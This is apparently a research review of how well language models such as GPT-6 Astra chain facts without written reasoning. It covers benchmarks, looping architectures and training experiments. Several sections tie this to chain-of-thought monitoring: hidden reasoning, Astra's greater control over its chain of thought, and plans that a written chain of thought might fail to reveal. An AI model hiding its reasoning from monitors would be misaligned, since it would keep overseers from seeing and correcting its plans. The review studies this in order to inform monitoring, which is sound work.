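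A score of 20 out of 20 is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. Likewise, 0 out of 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 17%, and 6 out of 20 (Sol's 30%) with a rate between about 12% and 54%. Astra's lead on both the sake question and the shortest airport question is much larger than chance would likely produce.

But this only covers repeated attempts at one prompt, and doesn't show that Astra would answer 83% of similar questions correctly. The repeats may not be independent either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found, in separate tests, that Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting and that its outputs hardly varied. If a model gives the same answer every time, 20 samples contain no more information than one. Subramani's scores of 20%, 62% and 70% show that Astra's answers vary on some questions, though probably less on questions that are easy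 for it.

The number of different prompts is a better guide to the strength of the evidence. If the two models were equally good and differed on ten unrelated prompts, Astra would lead on all ten in only one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) comparisons. But some of the 24 prompts are related, such as the four airport questions, so they amount to fewer than 24 independent tests. Even so, Astra never did worse and several of its leads are very large, so it is very unlikely that the two models are equally good at this.

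It is harder to determine how much better Astra is at two-hop questions. The printed examples are the ones Subramani found most instructive, and all are questions on which Sol did badly, so an average over them would exaggerate the gap between the two models. He described the study as unsystematic and suggested that someone else add error bars and more models.

The questions also mix recall of facts with letter-counting and spelling. The shortest airport question needs two facts, the inventor and the element, with a letter count between them, so it has two or three hops depending on whether the count is treated as one. Subramani thought the hop counts in his own charts might be one too low. His estimate of four or five hops for Astra and two or three for Sol is best read as an impression of how the two models compare.

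He didn't report how well either model answered the separate steps. Sol can almost certainly name the grain used in sake, but it may be unable to count the letters in a surname without writing them out, even when given the surname. Its failures would then be weak evidence of how it combines facts. Guessing is a smaller concern. Surnames are short, so only about ten elements are plausible answers to the airport question, and some of Sol's 30% may be luck, but Astra's 100% is much too high to come from guessing.

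Subramani also didn't test any other company's models.

### Could Astra have been reasoning out of sight?

Subramani could only ask Astra not to reason and then check how many reasoning tokens it used. OpenAI has a setting that turns reasoning off completely, but said when it released the model that it had no plans to make the setting available.

Astra seems to comply. The tests for *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* included 71,000 samples with filler tokens or matching controls, and the interface reported no hidden reasoning in any of them. Subramani added that Astra got some of the hardest questions wrong, which would be odd if it could secretly work through them step by step.

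In its own tests with reasoning switched off, OpenAI also found that the set of tasks Astra could do was "greatly expanded compared to prior models". This included tasks that call for an immediate number, where a model can't move its reasoning into the visible answer. Hidden reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol.

### Recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explained the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. It has 22 layers and passes its internal states through all of them twice before it produces a token, so it gets 44 layers of computation from the weights of 22.

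Looping addresses the problem of layer order. If a model identifies John Lennon too late in the first pass to look up his spouse, it can find Yoko Ono in the second pass, which starts with Lennon already identified.

Subramani proposed this as the likely reason for Astra's results. As another advantage, he noted that a loop passes the model's full internal state back to the early layers, while a written chain of thought passes back only one token at a time.

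A simple calculation shows how much a second pass could help. Assume a model stores each fact once, at a random layer, and nothing else limits it. It can follow a chain of k facts in one pass only if they are stored in the right order, which has probability 1/k!. A second pass lets it start again from the bottom layer once, which raises the probability to (2ᵏ − k)/k!.

| Facts in the chain | One pass | Two passes |
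|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

Doubling the number of ordinary layers would not have the same effect if the model still stored each fact only once, because the facts would be just as likely to be in the wrong order. The chances would still be those in the "one pass" column. A deeper model could store copies of a fact in several places, but the copies would take up parameters. So a looped model could be much better at chains than an unlooped model with the same total depth.

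The figures show that a modest amount of looping could, in principle, produce a large improvement on questions like Subramani's. They are not predictions for Astra, since real models don't meet these assumptions.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that looping helps models use the facts they know without teaching them more. Raschka describes a June 2025 paper, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged but improved accuracy on multi-step mathematics problems. This result is consistent with Astra knowing about as many facts as an unlooped model of its size and chaining them better. But mathematics problems differ from two-hop questions, and the paper did not test Astra.

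How Astra uses looping is uncertain. Raschka considered it highly likely that the model uses it, but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed this. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had criticised the original story for causing undue alarm. They said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses some.

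### OpenAI's explanation

Pachocki also said, more specifically, that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He was correcting the impression that Astra could reason internally for a very long time. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026) and Raschka both quote this statement.

The statement rules out a model that loops hundreds of times before each token, but looping could still have caused the jump on multi-hop questions, since the calculation above needs only two passes. The statement also compares Astra with GPT-4, but the relevant comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra had twice, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI has not published the depth of any of the three.

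OpenAI's researchers preferred a different explanation. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that Tomek Korbak, who had worked on the two-hop study by Balesni and colleagues, thought Astra had become harder to monitor because of "a jump in intelligence" rather than changes to its architecture. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that improved pretraining had made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

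Neither Korbak nor OpenAI was discussing two-hop questions in particular. Korbak's subject was monitoring, which also depends on how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes had not caused Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. It did not say the same about Astra's greater ability to answer without a chain of thought, although it found that the two had risen together.

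Subramani objected that "more intelligent" is not a mechanism, and that something specific must allow the model to retrieve and use more facts in sequence. This is fair, but better pretraining could provide a mechanism. For example, a model might learn to recognise the bridge entity in earlier layers, or store common facts in more than one place. Either would leave it more room for a second lookup.

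Earlier models provide a stronger objection. Opus 4.5 was more capable than Opus 4 for most purposes but did worse on Greenblatt's questions, which would be surprising if general ability were enough to raise two-hop accuracy. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* makes a similar argument from the mathematics results. It gives an informal estimate that gains in general ability would bring Astra to a time horizon of between 5 and 9 minutes, but the measured horizon was 30.9 minutes. Leaked problems might account for part of the difference, but theGap still suggests that something else changed.

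Two months later, OpenAI's position had shifted somewhat. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with lower perplexity in the base model (meaning the model predicts text better after pretraining) and with "some architectural changes". The perplexity finding supports Pachocki's account. The architecture finding is hard to reconcile with Korbak's suggestion that architecture played no part, unless Astra lacks the changes that help.

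The two causes are also hard to separate, because looping can itself make a model better at predicting text, and some of its benefit would therefore look like better pretraining. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study cited by Raschka, compared looped and ordinary models with similar compute requirements. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training compute to predict text equally well.

The most useful experiment would train two models, one with looping and one without, on the same data until they predict text equally well, then give both the same two-hop questions. If the looped model did much better, general ability couldn't be the whole explanation. For now, looping seems the more plausible cause of such a large jump on chains of facts, probably helped by better pretraining. That judgement rests mostly on how well looping fits the task, since nobody outside OpenAI can test Astra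 without its loops.

### Leaked questions

Subramani wrote his prompts after Astra's release, so a leak into its training data can't explain its 100-point lead on one of them. He had suspected that leaks explained the mathematics results, but dropped that suspicion after seeing how well Astra did on the new questions. A leak could still have inflated the mathematics score.

Training on similar questions could have helped Astra. Several of Subramani's prompts end by turning a number into an element, which is also one of the main templates in Greenblatt's two-hop test, whose code had been public since January 2026. If OpenAI had trained Astra to answer such questions immediately, the model could have become good at the type without having seen any particular example. Gao excluded such training from his forecast for the same reason. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and it wouldn't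 easily explain Astra's success on the questions about the physicist, which have a different form.

Astra came too late for Gao's deadline. Subramani wasn't sure whether it would have qualified otherwise, because Gao accepted architectural changes only if they were roughly equivalent to a reasonable increase in compute or data.

### Models released after Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026, and no two-hop test of GPT-6.2 appears to have been published by early December. Subramani's prompts could be run on it quickly, but a high score would be less convincing than Astra's because the answers may be in GPT-6.2's training data. He left the answers out of one copy of his post to prevent this, but the version on his own website includes them along with the reasoning. A fair test would put new questions of the same types to GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol.

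## Comparison with other abilities of the same models

OpenAI's researchers suggested that a jump in general intelligence explained Astra's results. If so, two-hop accuracy should rise roughly in step with a model's other abilities. Testing models with one requirement removed at a time (recalling the facts, chaining them, or answering without written reasoning) helps show what makes two-hop questions difficult. A general index of capability can show whether the best models overall are also the best at answering them.

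### With every fact in the prompt

Greenblatt's experiment with tables removed the need to recall anything. For a question about the Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, the prompt listed the winner for every year the question could refer to. With the question and tables repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on two or three lookups, whereas from memory it got fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions right. The control by Detkov and colleagues showed the same contrast. Greenblatt ran the experiment only on Opus 4.5, so it can't show how this ability changed between generations.

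Chain length still matters when the facts are in the prompt. Opus 4.5 scored 100% on two-hop and three-hop questions, but its accuracy fell to somewhere above 75% on four-hop questions. If each lookup had the same independent chance of success, 75% on four hops would imply about 93% per lookup, and therefore 87% on two hops and 80% on three. Instead, the model's errors begin only at four hops, as one would expect if it runs out of layers.

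GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on 1,000 lookup-chain questions, with chains of up to ten lookups, in a test by the researchers who estimated its time horizon. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 63% on the same task.

These figures are not directly comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on factual two-hop questions. A lookup chain tests whether a model can match one entry to the next, not whether it can recall the entries. The 63% is also an average over chains of different lengths. If lengths from one to ten were equally common, a model that was perfect up to six lookups and failed on anything longer would score 60% overall and 100% on two lookups. Astra's results show that the two abilities can differ widely in the same model, since it got only 20% on the longest version of Subramani's airport question, which has fewer than ten steps.

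The same researchers tested both models on many other tasks without written reasoning. These are some of the results:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level exam questions with text answers | 69% | 78% |
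| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Astra's largest gains are on tasks whose prompts contain most of what the model needs. Its scores on crosswords and exam questions, which depend more on memory, improved much less. This fits the idea that Astra is better at carrying out steps in sequence and doesn't simply know more. However, Sudoku scores hardly improved even though Sudoku requires no outside facts, and the exam score had less room to rise.

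### Adding facts instead of chaining them

Greenblatt's sums require a model to recall facts and add them, but no fact depends on another. In one of his five-fact questions, the model must add the number of peaks over 8,000 metres, the atomic number of silicon, the number of eclogues Virgil wrote, René Magritte's age at death, and the number of string quartets Shostakovich composed. The answer is 14 + 14 + 10 + 68 + 15 = 121.

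With only two facts, removing the chain makes a big difference:

| | Sum of two facts | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | below 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 60% |

Filler tokens also helped much less with two-fact sums, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score by about two points, from 86.7%, compared with 14 points on two-hop questions. There was less room for improvement on the sums, but the difference also suggests that the model had little trouble finding two unrelated facts without filler tokens.

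Models did worse on longer sums than Greenblatt expected. He recalled that, after seeing the results on chains, he had expected them to get about 50% of the five-fact sums right, but he hadn't written down a prediction.

Unreliable recall of single facts doesn't seem to be enough to explain this. If Gemini 3 Pro retrieved each fact independently with probability q and always added correctly, its score on two-fact sums would give

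q² = 0.89, so q ≈ 0.94 and q⁵ ≈ 0.75

The model should then have answered about 75% of the five-fact sums correctly, well above even Greenblatt's guess. Either recall becomes less reliable when a model needs many facts at once, or the addition goes wrong. A long sum removes the need to chain facts but adds arithmetic, so it does not test recall alone.

Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers were often close. Greenblatt reported, in reply to a reader, that on six-fact sums it came within ten of the right answer 75% of the time, where the median answer was 288. Its answers also tended to be too low, especially for three and four facts, and he suggested that it might sometimes skip a number. The close answers suggest that the model often recalled most of the facts, but not necessarily all of them, since a model that left out only Virgil's ten eclogues would still come within ten of the right total. In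 a chained question, a small error at one step usually makes the final answer wrong. For example, an atomic number of 46 instead of 47 gives palladium instead of silver.

### Direct and written answers on OmanicBench

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares direct answers with written reasoning on OmanicBench, a set of 967 four-step questions. In one, the model must name the political party in the country of *Candida*'s author that was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, there are 35 possible committees, and the party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael. Every question includes at least one mathematical step, so even the direct scores don't measure factual recall alone.

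When models correctly answered all four steps as separate questions, they answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Written reasoning helped them use what they knew, raising accuracy by 21.9 points, to about 82%. It couldn't make up for missing facts, so the benefit shrank as models got more of the separate steps wrong and disappeared when they got three wrong.

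The 60% is similar in spirit to latent composability, but it comes from multiple-choice questions with four options. If models guess at random whenever they can't work out the answer, the share they actually work out is

(0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 47%

The same correction lowers 82% to 76%. The single-step questions were also multiple-choice, so some of the models that answered all four correctly had probably guessed one.

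The tests covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), six from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5) and four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite). They also covered three Llama 3 models from Meta, five Qwen models from Alibaba, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two smaller DeepSeek-R1 models. Here are some of the multiple-choice scores, with the average length of the replies to the direct prompts:

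| Model | Direct | With written reasoning | Tokens in direct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 66.9% | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.4% | 71.7% | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 66.0% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52.0% | 73.1% | 112 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.0% | 76.7% | 332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% | 611 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.8% | 54.6% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.3% | 70.9% | 11 |

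The last column shows a serious problem with the results for Anthropic's models. The direct prompts asked for a letter or a short answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 611 tokens on average, which is easily enough to work through four steps. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4 by ten points here, the opposite of their order on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, but it also wrote about three times as much. Even a short reply doesn't guarantee that a model answered without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the direct prompt than when asked to reason in writing, which would make sense if it had reasoned in a hidden channel first.

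The comparison is cleaner among OpenAI's models. GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored practically the same as GPT-4o on direct answers. If the two newer models had been using hidden reasoning, their direct scores should have been much closer to their scores with written reasoning. Direct answers therefore did not measurably improve from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but the score then rose by almost 11 points with GPT-5.4. With 967 questions, the margin of error on each score is about three points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance.

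GPT-5.4 was also better at the single steps. Multiplying each model's accuracies on the four steps gives a rough estimate of how often it could do all four: 23% for GPT-5.2 and 42% for GPT-5.4. So some of the rise probably comes from doing more of the steps correctly rather than combining them better. OpenAI's scores with written reasoning changed little over the same period, so the flat direct scores aren't evidence that latent reasoning in particular had stalled.

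OmanicBench has some protection against shortcuts. Gu and colleagues discarded synthesised questions that at least two of four small models could answer. Human reviewers rated the questions on whether the wording gave the answer away and whether someone could skip steps, and the average score was 4.18 out of 5. A score of 4 means that the reasoning chain is intact but background details might help a model eliminate some answers.

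But unlike Yang and colleagues' dataset, this one was built without searching for documents that mention the first entity and the answer together. The answer options can also reveal intermediate steps. For the *Candida* question, the options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. A model can infer from these that the country is Ireland, so it doesn't need to identify Shaw or his nationality. It only has to calculate the year, 1933, and recall which party was founded then.

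Gu and colleagues also asked the questions without answer options, which prevents this shortcut. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o matched the reference answer exactly on 16.7% of questions, GPT-5.2 on 18.2% and GPT-5.4 on 22.9%. These scores also rise only slightly, but exact matching rejects correct answers that differ in form from the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on this measure with written reasoning than without it because it often gave the answer inside a long reply.

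### Two-hop accuracy and general capability

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α how steeply scores on it rise, the expected score is

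σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Models can take different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

The table puts Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 next to Greenblatt's two-hop results:

| Model | Index | 90% interval | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
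| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 140.9–144.5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | below 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 60% |

Without Opus 4.5, the two measures seem to rise together. In percentage points, two-hop accuracy rose more than twice as fast per index point from Opus 4 to Gemini 3 Pro as from GPT-4 to Opus 4. But the index assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, so log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better basis for comparison. After correcting the two-hop scores for a 5% guessing rate, the gains are:

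| | Index gain | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Opus 4 | 16.8 | 1.98 | 0.12 |
| Opus 4 to Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 1.29 | 0.13 |

On this measure, two-hop accuracy kept pace with general capability almost exactly. But that result depends on the filler tokens. Without them, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. If GPT-4 also scored 9.7% without them, two-hop accuracy rose nearly three times as fast per index point from Opus 4 to Gemini 3 Pro as from GPT-4 to Opus 4. The result also depends on which version of GPT-4 Greenblatt tested, because Epoch AI rates the June 2023 version about four points lower than the March one.

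Opus 4.5 doesn't fit either way. A curve through Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, using the scores with filler, predicts that a model with its index should get about 51% of the two-hop questions right, but it scored at least 20 points lower. Uncertainty in the index can't easily explain this, since the intervals for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 don't overlap. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro do overlap, yet Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy was at least 29 points higher. Some of that lead may come from its better recall of award winners.

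Four models are far too few to estimate how strongly the two abilities are related. Assuming that Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-4, the rankings by two-hop accuracy and by the index differ only in the order of two neighbouring models. If the abilities were unrelated, rankings at least this close would occur 17% of the time (in 4 of the 24 possible orders). The models also come from three companies, which adds differences that neither score captures. But the two Opus models remain a clear exception to the trend. Epoch AI's earlier figures put the four models in the same order, so the exception doesn't depend on the latest version of the index.

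Part of the mismatch probably comes from what the index measures. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 59 benchmarks and uses each model's best result across settings, such as how much the model reasons before answering. Many test mathematics, programming or long tasks on a computer, and only a few, such as SimpleQA Verified and TriviaQA, mainly test factual recall. A model that becomes much better at written reasoning can therefore gain several points even if it gets no better at answering without it.

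An older version of Epoch AI's index gives separate scores for some models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without it and 142.5 with it. Opus 4, released four months earlier, scored 138.4 and 139.9. Sonnet 4.5 was ahead only with extended reasoning, and even without it, both models could write out steps in their replies. That version has no score for Opus 4.5, but if Opus 4.5 improved in the same way, much of its seven-point lead over Opus 4 came from reasoning that a two-hop test doesn't allow.

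## Training experiments and internal measurements

Claude Opus 4.5 could state nearly every fact in Greenblatt's two-hop test, yet it combined them less often than Opus 4 did. Benchmark scores can't show what differed inside the two models, so researchers have looked for causes in models they can train or inspect. They train a model on invented facts, so that they know exactly what it was trained on, or measure its internal states while it answers.

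### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". The two-hop question for this pair is where Russ's spouse was born. No model could have learned these pairings before, and the names are ordinary words so that each is a single token.

For 450 of the pairs, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents, and were then tested on the two-hop questions. With 30 paraphrases of each item, the training set had 68,580 examples.

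Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data. All four models learned the single facts and answered the new two-hop questions well with a chain of thought. Without one, none did better than chance, and Llama 3 8B got every question wrong.

A score of zero can hide partial progress, because a model may give the right city more probability than before without ranking it first. The researchers therefore also measured the loss of the two open models, which falls as the probability of the right answer rises. The loss was almost the same for the right cities as for cities taken at random from other questions, so the models had not begun to favour the right answers.

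Llama 3 8B did answer some questions correctly when the two facts in each pair appeared in the same training document. It also answered some correctly without fine-tuning, when the prompt contained the two facts mixed in with ten other pairs.

The same-document result is weak evidence of latent reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that if "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in one text, a model can learn to connect the two directly. Accuracy fell when they put facts about other people between the two sentences, and it returned to chance with ten other pairs in between.

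Their most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and then asked who created her favourite language. The answer, Martin Odersky, had to come from pretraining. No text could have linked him to her, so a direct association between the two can't explain a correct answer.

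| What Llama 3 8B had to combine | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Two invented facts from separate documents | 0% |
| Two invented facts from the same document | above chance |
| Two invented facts in the prompt | above chance |
| One invented fact and one natural fact | about 20% |

The 20% is an average over 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, and results varied a lot between kinds of entity. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the natural ones. If it answered two-hop questions correctly only when it could recall both facts, it succeeded on roughly 0.20 / 0.65, or 31%, of those questions.

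### Why the authors dropped "The Two-Hop Curse"

The first version of the paper, from late 2024, did not include the experiment with natural facts. Its title was *The Two-Hop Curse*, after the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. This version reported that models completely failed to combine facts they had learned separately, and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation of language models.

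Balesni and colleagues later added a notice to that version, warning that recent research had produced contradictory evidence and asking readers to wait for a revision. The Nadia experiment, which follows a design by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, then directly contradicted the general claim. The model combined the facts about Nadia and Scala some of the time, even though it had learned them from separate texts. The revised paper has a more cautious title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

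These experiments can underestimate or overestimate a model's ability to combine facts without written reasoning. Someone who ran only the experiment with two invented facts would conclude that models lack this ability, and might then trust a written chain of thought to reveal any dangerous plan. That conclusion would be wrong, because the model failed due to the artificial way it learned the facts. Someone who tested only natural facts could credit a model with latent reasoning when it had merely read documents that mention both entities.

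False successes are the bigger problem when comparing model generations, because newer models have usually memorised more associations. False failures matter when a researcher uses results from a small fine-tuned model to argue that large models can't do something.

The researchers could not explain why one natural fact made such a difference. Preliminary tests ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases. They suspected a mismatch in how the model represents the bridge entity. When a model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", it learns to produce Hay as an output, but finding Hay's birthplace requires Hay as an input, and the two internal forms may not match. This could explain why the model fails to combine two invented facts, but not why it combines an invented fact about Nadia with a natural fact about Scala.

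### Learning each fact twice

Johnston and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, approached the problem by asking how much a model has to store. Take a group of N people, each of whom has R relations to others in the group, such as mother or boss. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a program could keep one table f of all the relations and use it twice:

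answer = f(f(Bob, mother), boss)

A standard transformer can't reuse a table in this way, because it goes through the layers that hold it only once. It could instead store one copy of the table in its early layers and another in its later ones. Or it could give up on combining facts and memorise the answer to every two-hop question separately. These options need very different amounts of storage. A relation to one of N people takes log₂ N bits, so for 1,000 people with 17 relations each:

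| Method | Bits to store | With 1,000 people and 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| One table, used twice | N × R × log₂ N | about 170,000 |
| Two copies of the table | 2 × N × R × log₂ N | about 340,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | N × R² × log₂ N | about 2.9 million |

Earlier research had found that a well-trained transformer can store about two bits of factual information per parameter. At that rate, the three methods would need about 85,000, 170,000 and 1.4 million parameters. Johnston and Belrose trained models of many sizes on facts about invented people until the models stopped improving. They then compared how much each model had learned with how much each method would allow a model of that size to learn.

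Two copies of the table fitted the results best when the models answered immediately. When the models wrote out the middle step, they could use the same table again, and the results came close to the figure for a single table, as the argument predicts.

The measurements are rough. On single facts the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of two, and the results for deeper models were less consistent. Johnston and Belrose describe the fit as questionable.

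Their tests on new questions support the same conclusion more directly. The training data included every fact as a single-hop question, but the researchers left some facts out of one or both positions in the two-hop questions. Without a chain of thought, a model could answer a new two-hop question only if its two-hop training questions had included each fact in the same position. For example, suppose Bob's mother is Ann and Ann's boss is Mary. A model that had learned the second fact from a single-hop question still couldn't use it to name Bob's mother's boss unless another two-hop training question had required that fact as its second step.

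The data could also prevent a model from learning to combine facts. When each person had only four relations, the small models memorised two-hop answers one by one, barely learned the single facts and got none of the new questions right. They would have done better overall by combining facts, but the memorised answers had filled their limited capacity. In the main experiments, where models did learn to combine facts, two-hop questions took about ten times as long to learn as single-fact questions.

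In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two to four facts. The models learned to answer without written steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain.

If models need two copies of a fact, that would fit the suggestion that Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5 because it was bigger, since single-fact tests don't show whether a model has stored a fact twice.

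### Practice with the second fact

An August 2026 paper shows more precisely what kind of practice a model needs. For *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbols that stood for entities and relations. The model saw every single fact. It also saw two-hop questions, but only ones made from a subset of the facts, which can be called the practised facts. The researchers then tested all four combinations:

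| First fact practised? | Second fact practised? | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | improved later in training |
| Yes | No | near chance throughout |
| No | No | near chance throughout |

The model's success depended on whether it had previously used the second fact as a second step. With enough training, it could answer questions whose first fact had never appeared in a two-hop question.

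Measurements inside the model suggest why. On two-hop questions, the model identified the bridge entity by layer 5, which left the upper layers to find the answer. On single questions such as "Who is John Lennon's spouse?", the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output, a step that a simple linear formula could predict almost perfectly. Training on single questions therefore did not train the upper layers to look up a spouse.

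To test this explanation, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy rose substantially on the two combinations that had failed. With looping, in which the bottom four and top four layers shared parameters, the model generalised to all four combinations, because anything the lower layers learned about a fact was also available in the upper ones.

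The table also fits the results that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. In their test with two invented facts, the models had never used either fact in a two-hop question, which is the situation in the last row. In the Nadia example, only the first fact was new. Ordinary text often refers to something indirectly and then says more about it, so pretraining had probably given the model some practice using facts about Scala as a second step. That would put the question in the second row. This is only an interpretation, because nobody can check how often Llama's training text used each fact this way. Balesni and colleagues also didn't test the reverse case, with a natural first fact and an invented second one, which the models should fail if the interpretation is right.

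Johnston and Belrose's models also failed when the first fact was unpractised. Model size may explain the different results, since their largest model had 15 million parameters, while the eight-layer model had roughly 57 million, not counting its vocabulary. The eight-layer model also succeeded with unpractised first facts only late in training, so a model with less spare capacity might never have done so.

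There may be an easier way to give a model this practice. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added items to their synthetic training data that mapped each bridge entity to itself. Models trained with these items could combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop question. Without them, a model can learn "Hay" as an answer and "Hay" as a subject using unrelated internal features, because learning the single facts doesn't require connecting the two.

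These experiments suggest that newer models may do better partly because their training text uses more facts as second steps. The effect would be greatest for facts that many documents mention in different ways. Particularly good coverage of awards in Gemini 3 Pro's training could explain why it leads on questions about award winners but not on questions about states and elements.

### The form in which a model stores a fact

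In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) located the problem with taught facts inside the model. The experiments change real facts instead of inventing people. For example, a model learns that a real person is now a citizen of Japan, then has to name the head of state of that person's country. Any association from pretraining points to the old country, so a shortcut would produce the wrong answer.

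Ordinary fine-tuning taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to state 97–100% of the new facts. Before training, the models knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step. Yet after it, they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that used the new facts, compared with 51–54% for the same chains with the original facts.

To find out when the second lookup needs the bridge entity, Shi inserted the model's own internal state for that entity into one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this helped at layers 2 to 10 but not at late layers. The bridge entity therefore has to be available by the middle of the model.

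After fine-tuning, the internal state at layer 24, where the second lookup finishes using the bridge entity, was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before. The model could name the new country, Japan, because training had changed its processing near the output, but the second lookup often still used the old country.

The second lookup was undamaged. When Shi replaced the faulty state with the original model's state for the new entity and changed nothing else, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method.

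Shi then built the correct state into training, with a method called LEGIBLE. Let h be the model's internal state after it reads "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and let e be the original model's state after it reads "This is about Japan". Both come from the same layer. The method adds a penalty for the distance between them:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

A second penalty keeps the states for other people where they were. The training data includes no two-hop questions. These are the results on 213 questions, with no written reasoning:

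| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New fact, LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The method also worked on the test with one invented and one natural fact. Llama 3 8B scored 17% after ordinary fine-tuning, close to the 20% Balesni and colleagues reported, and 49% with LEGIBLE. The model scored 67% when the question named the real entity directly, so 49% is about three-quarters of what it could have achieved.

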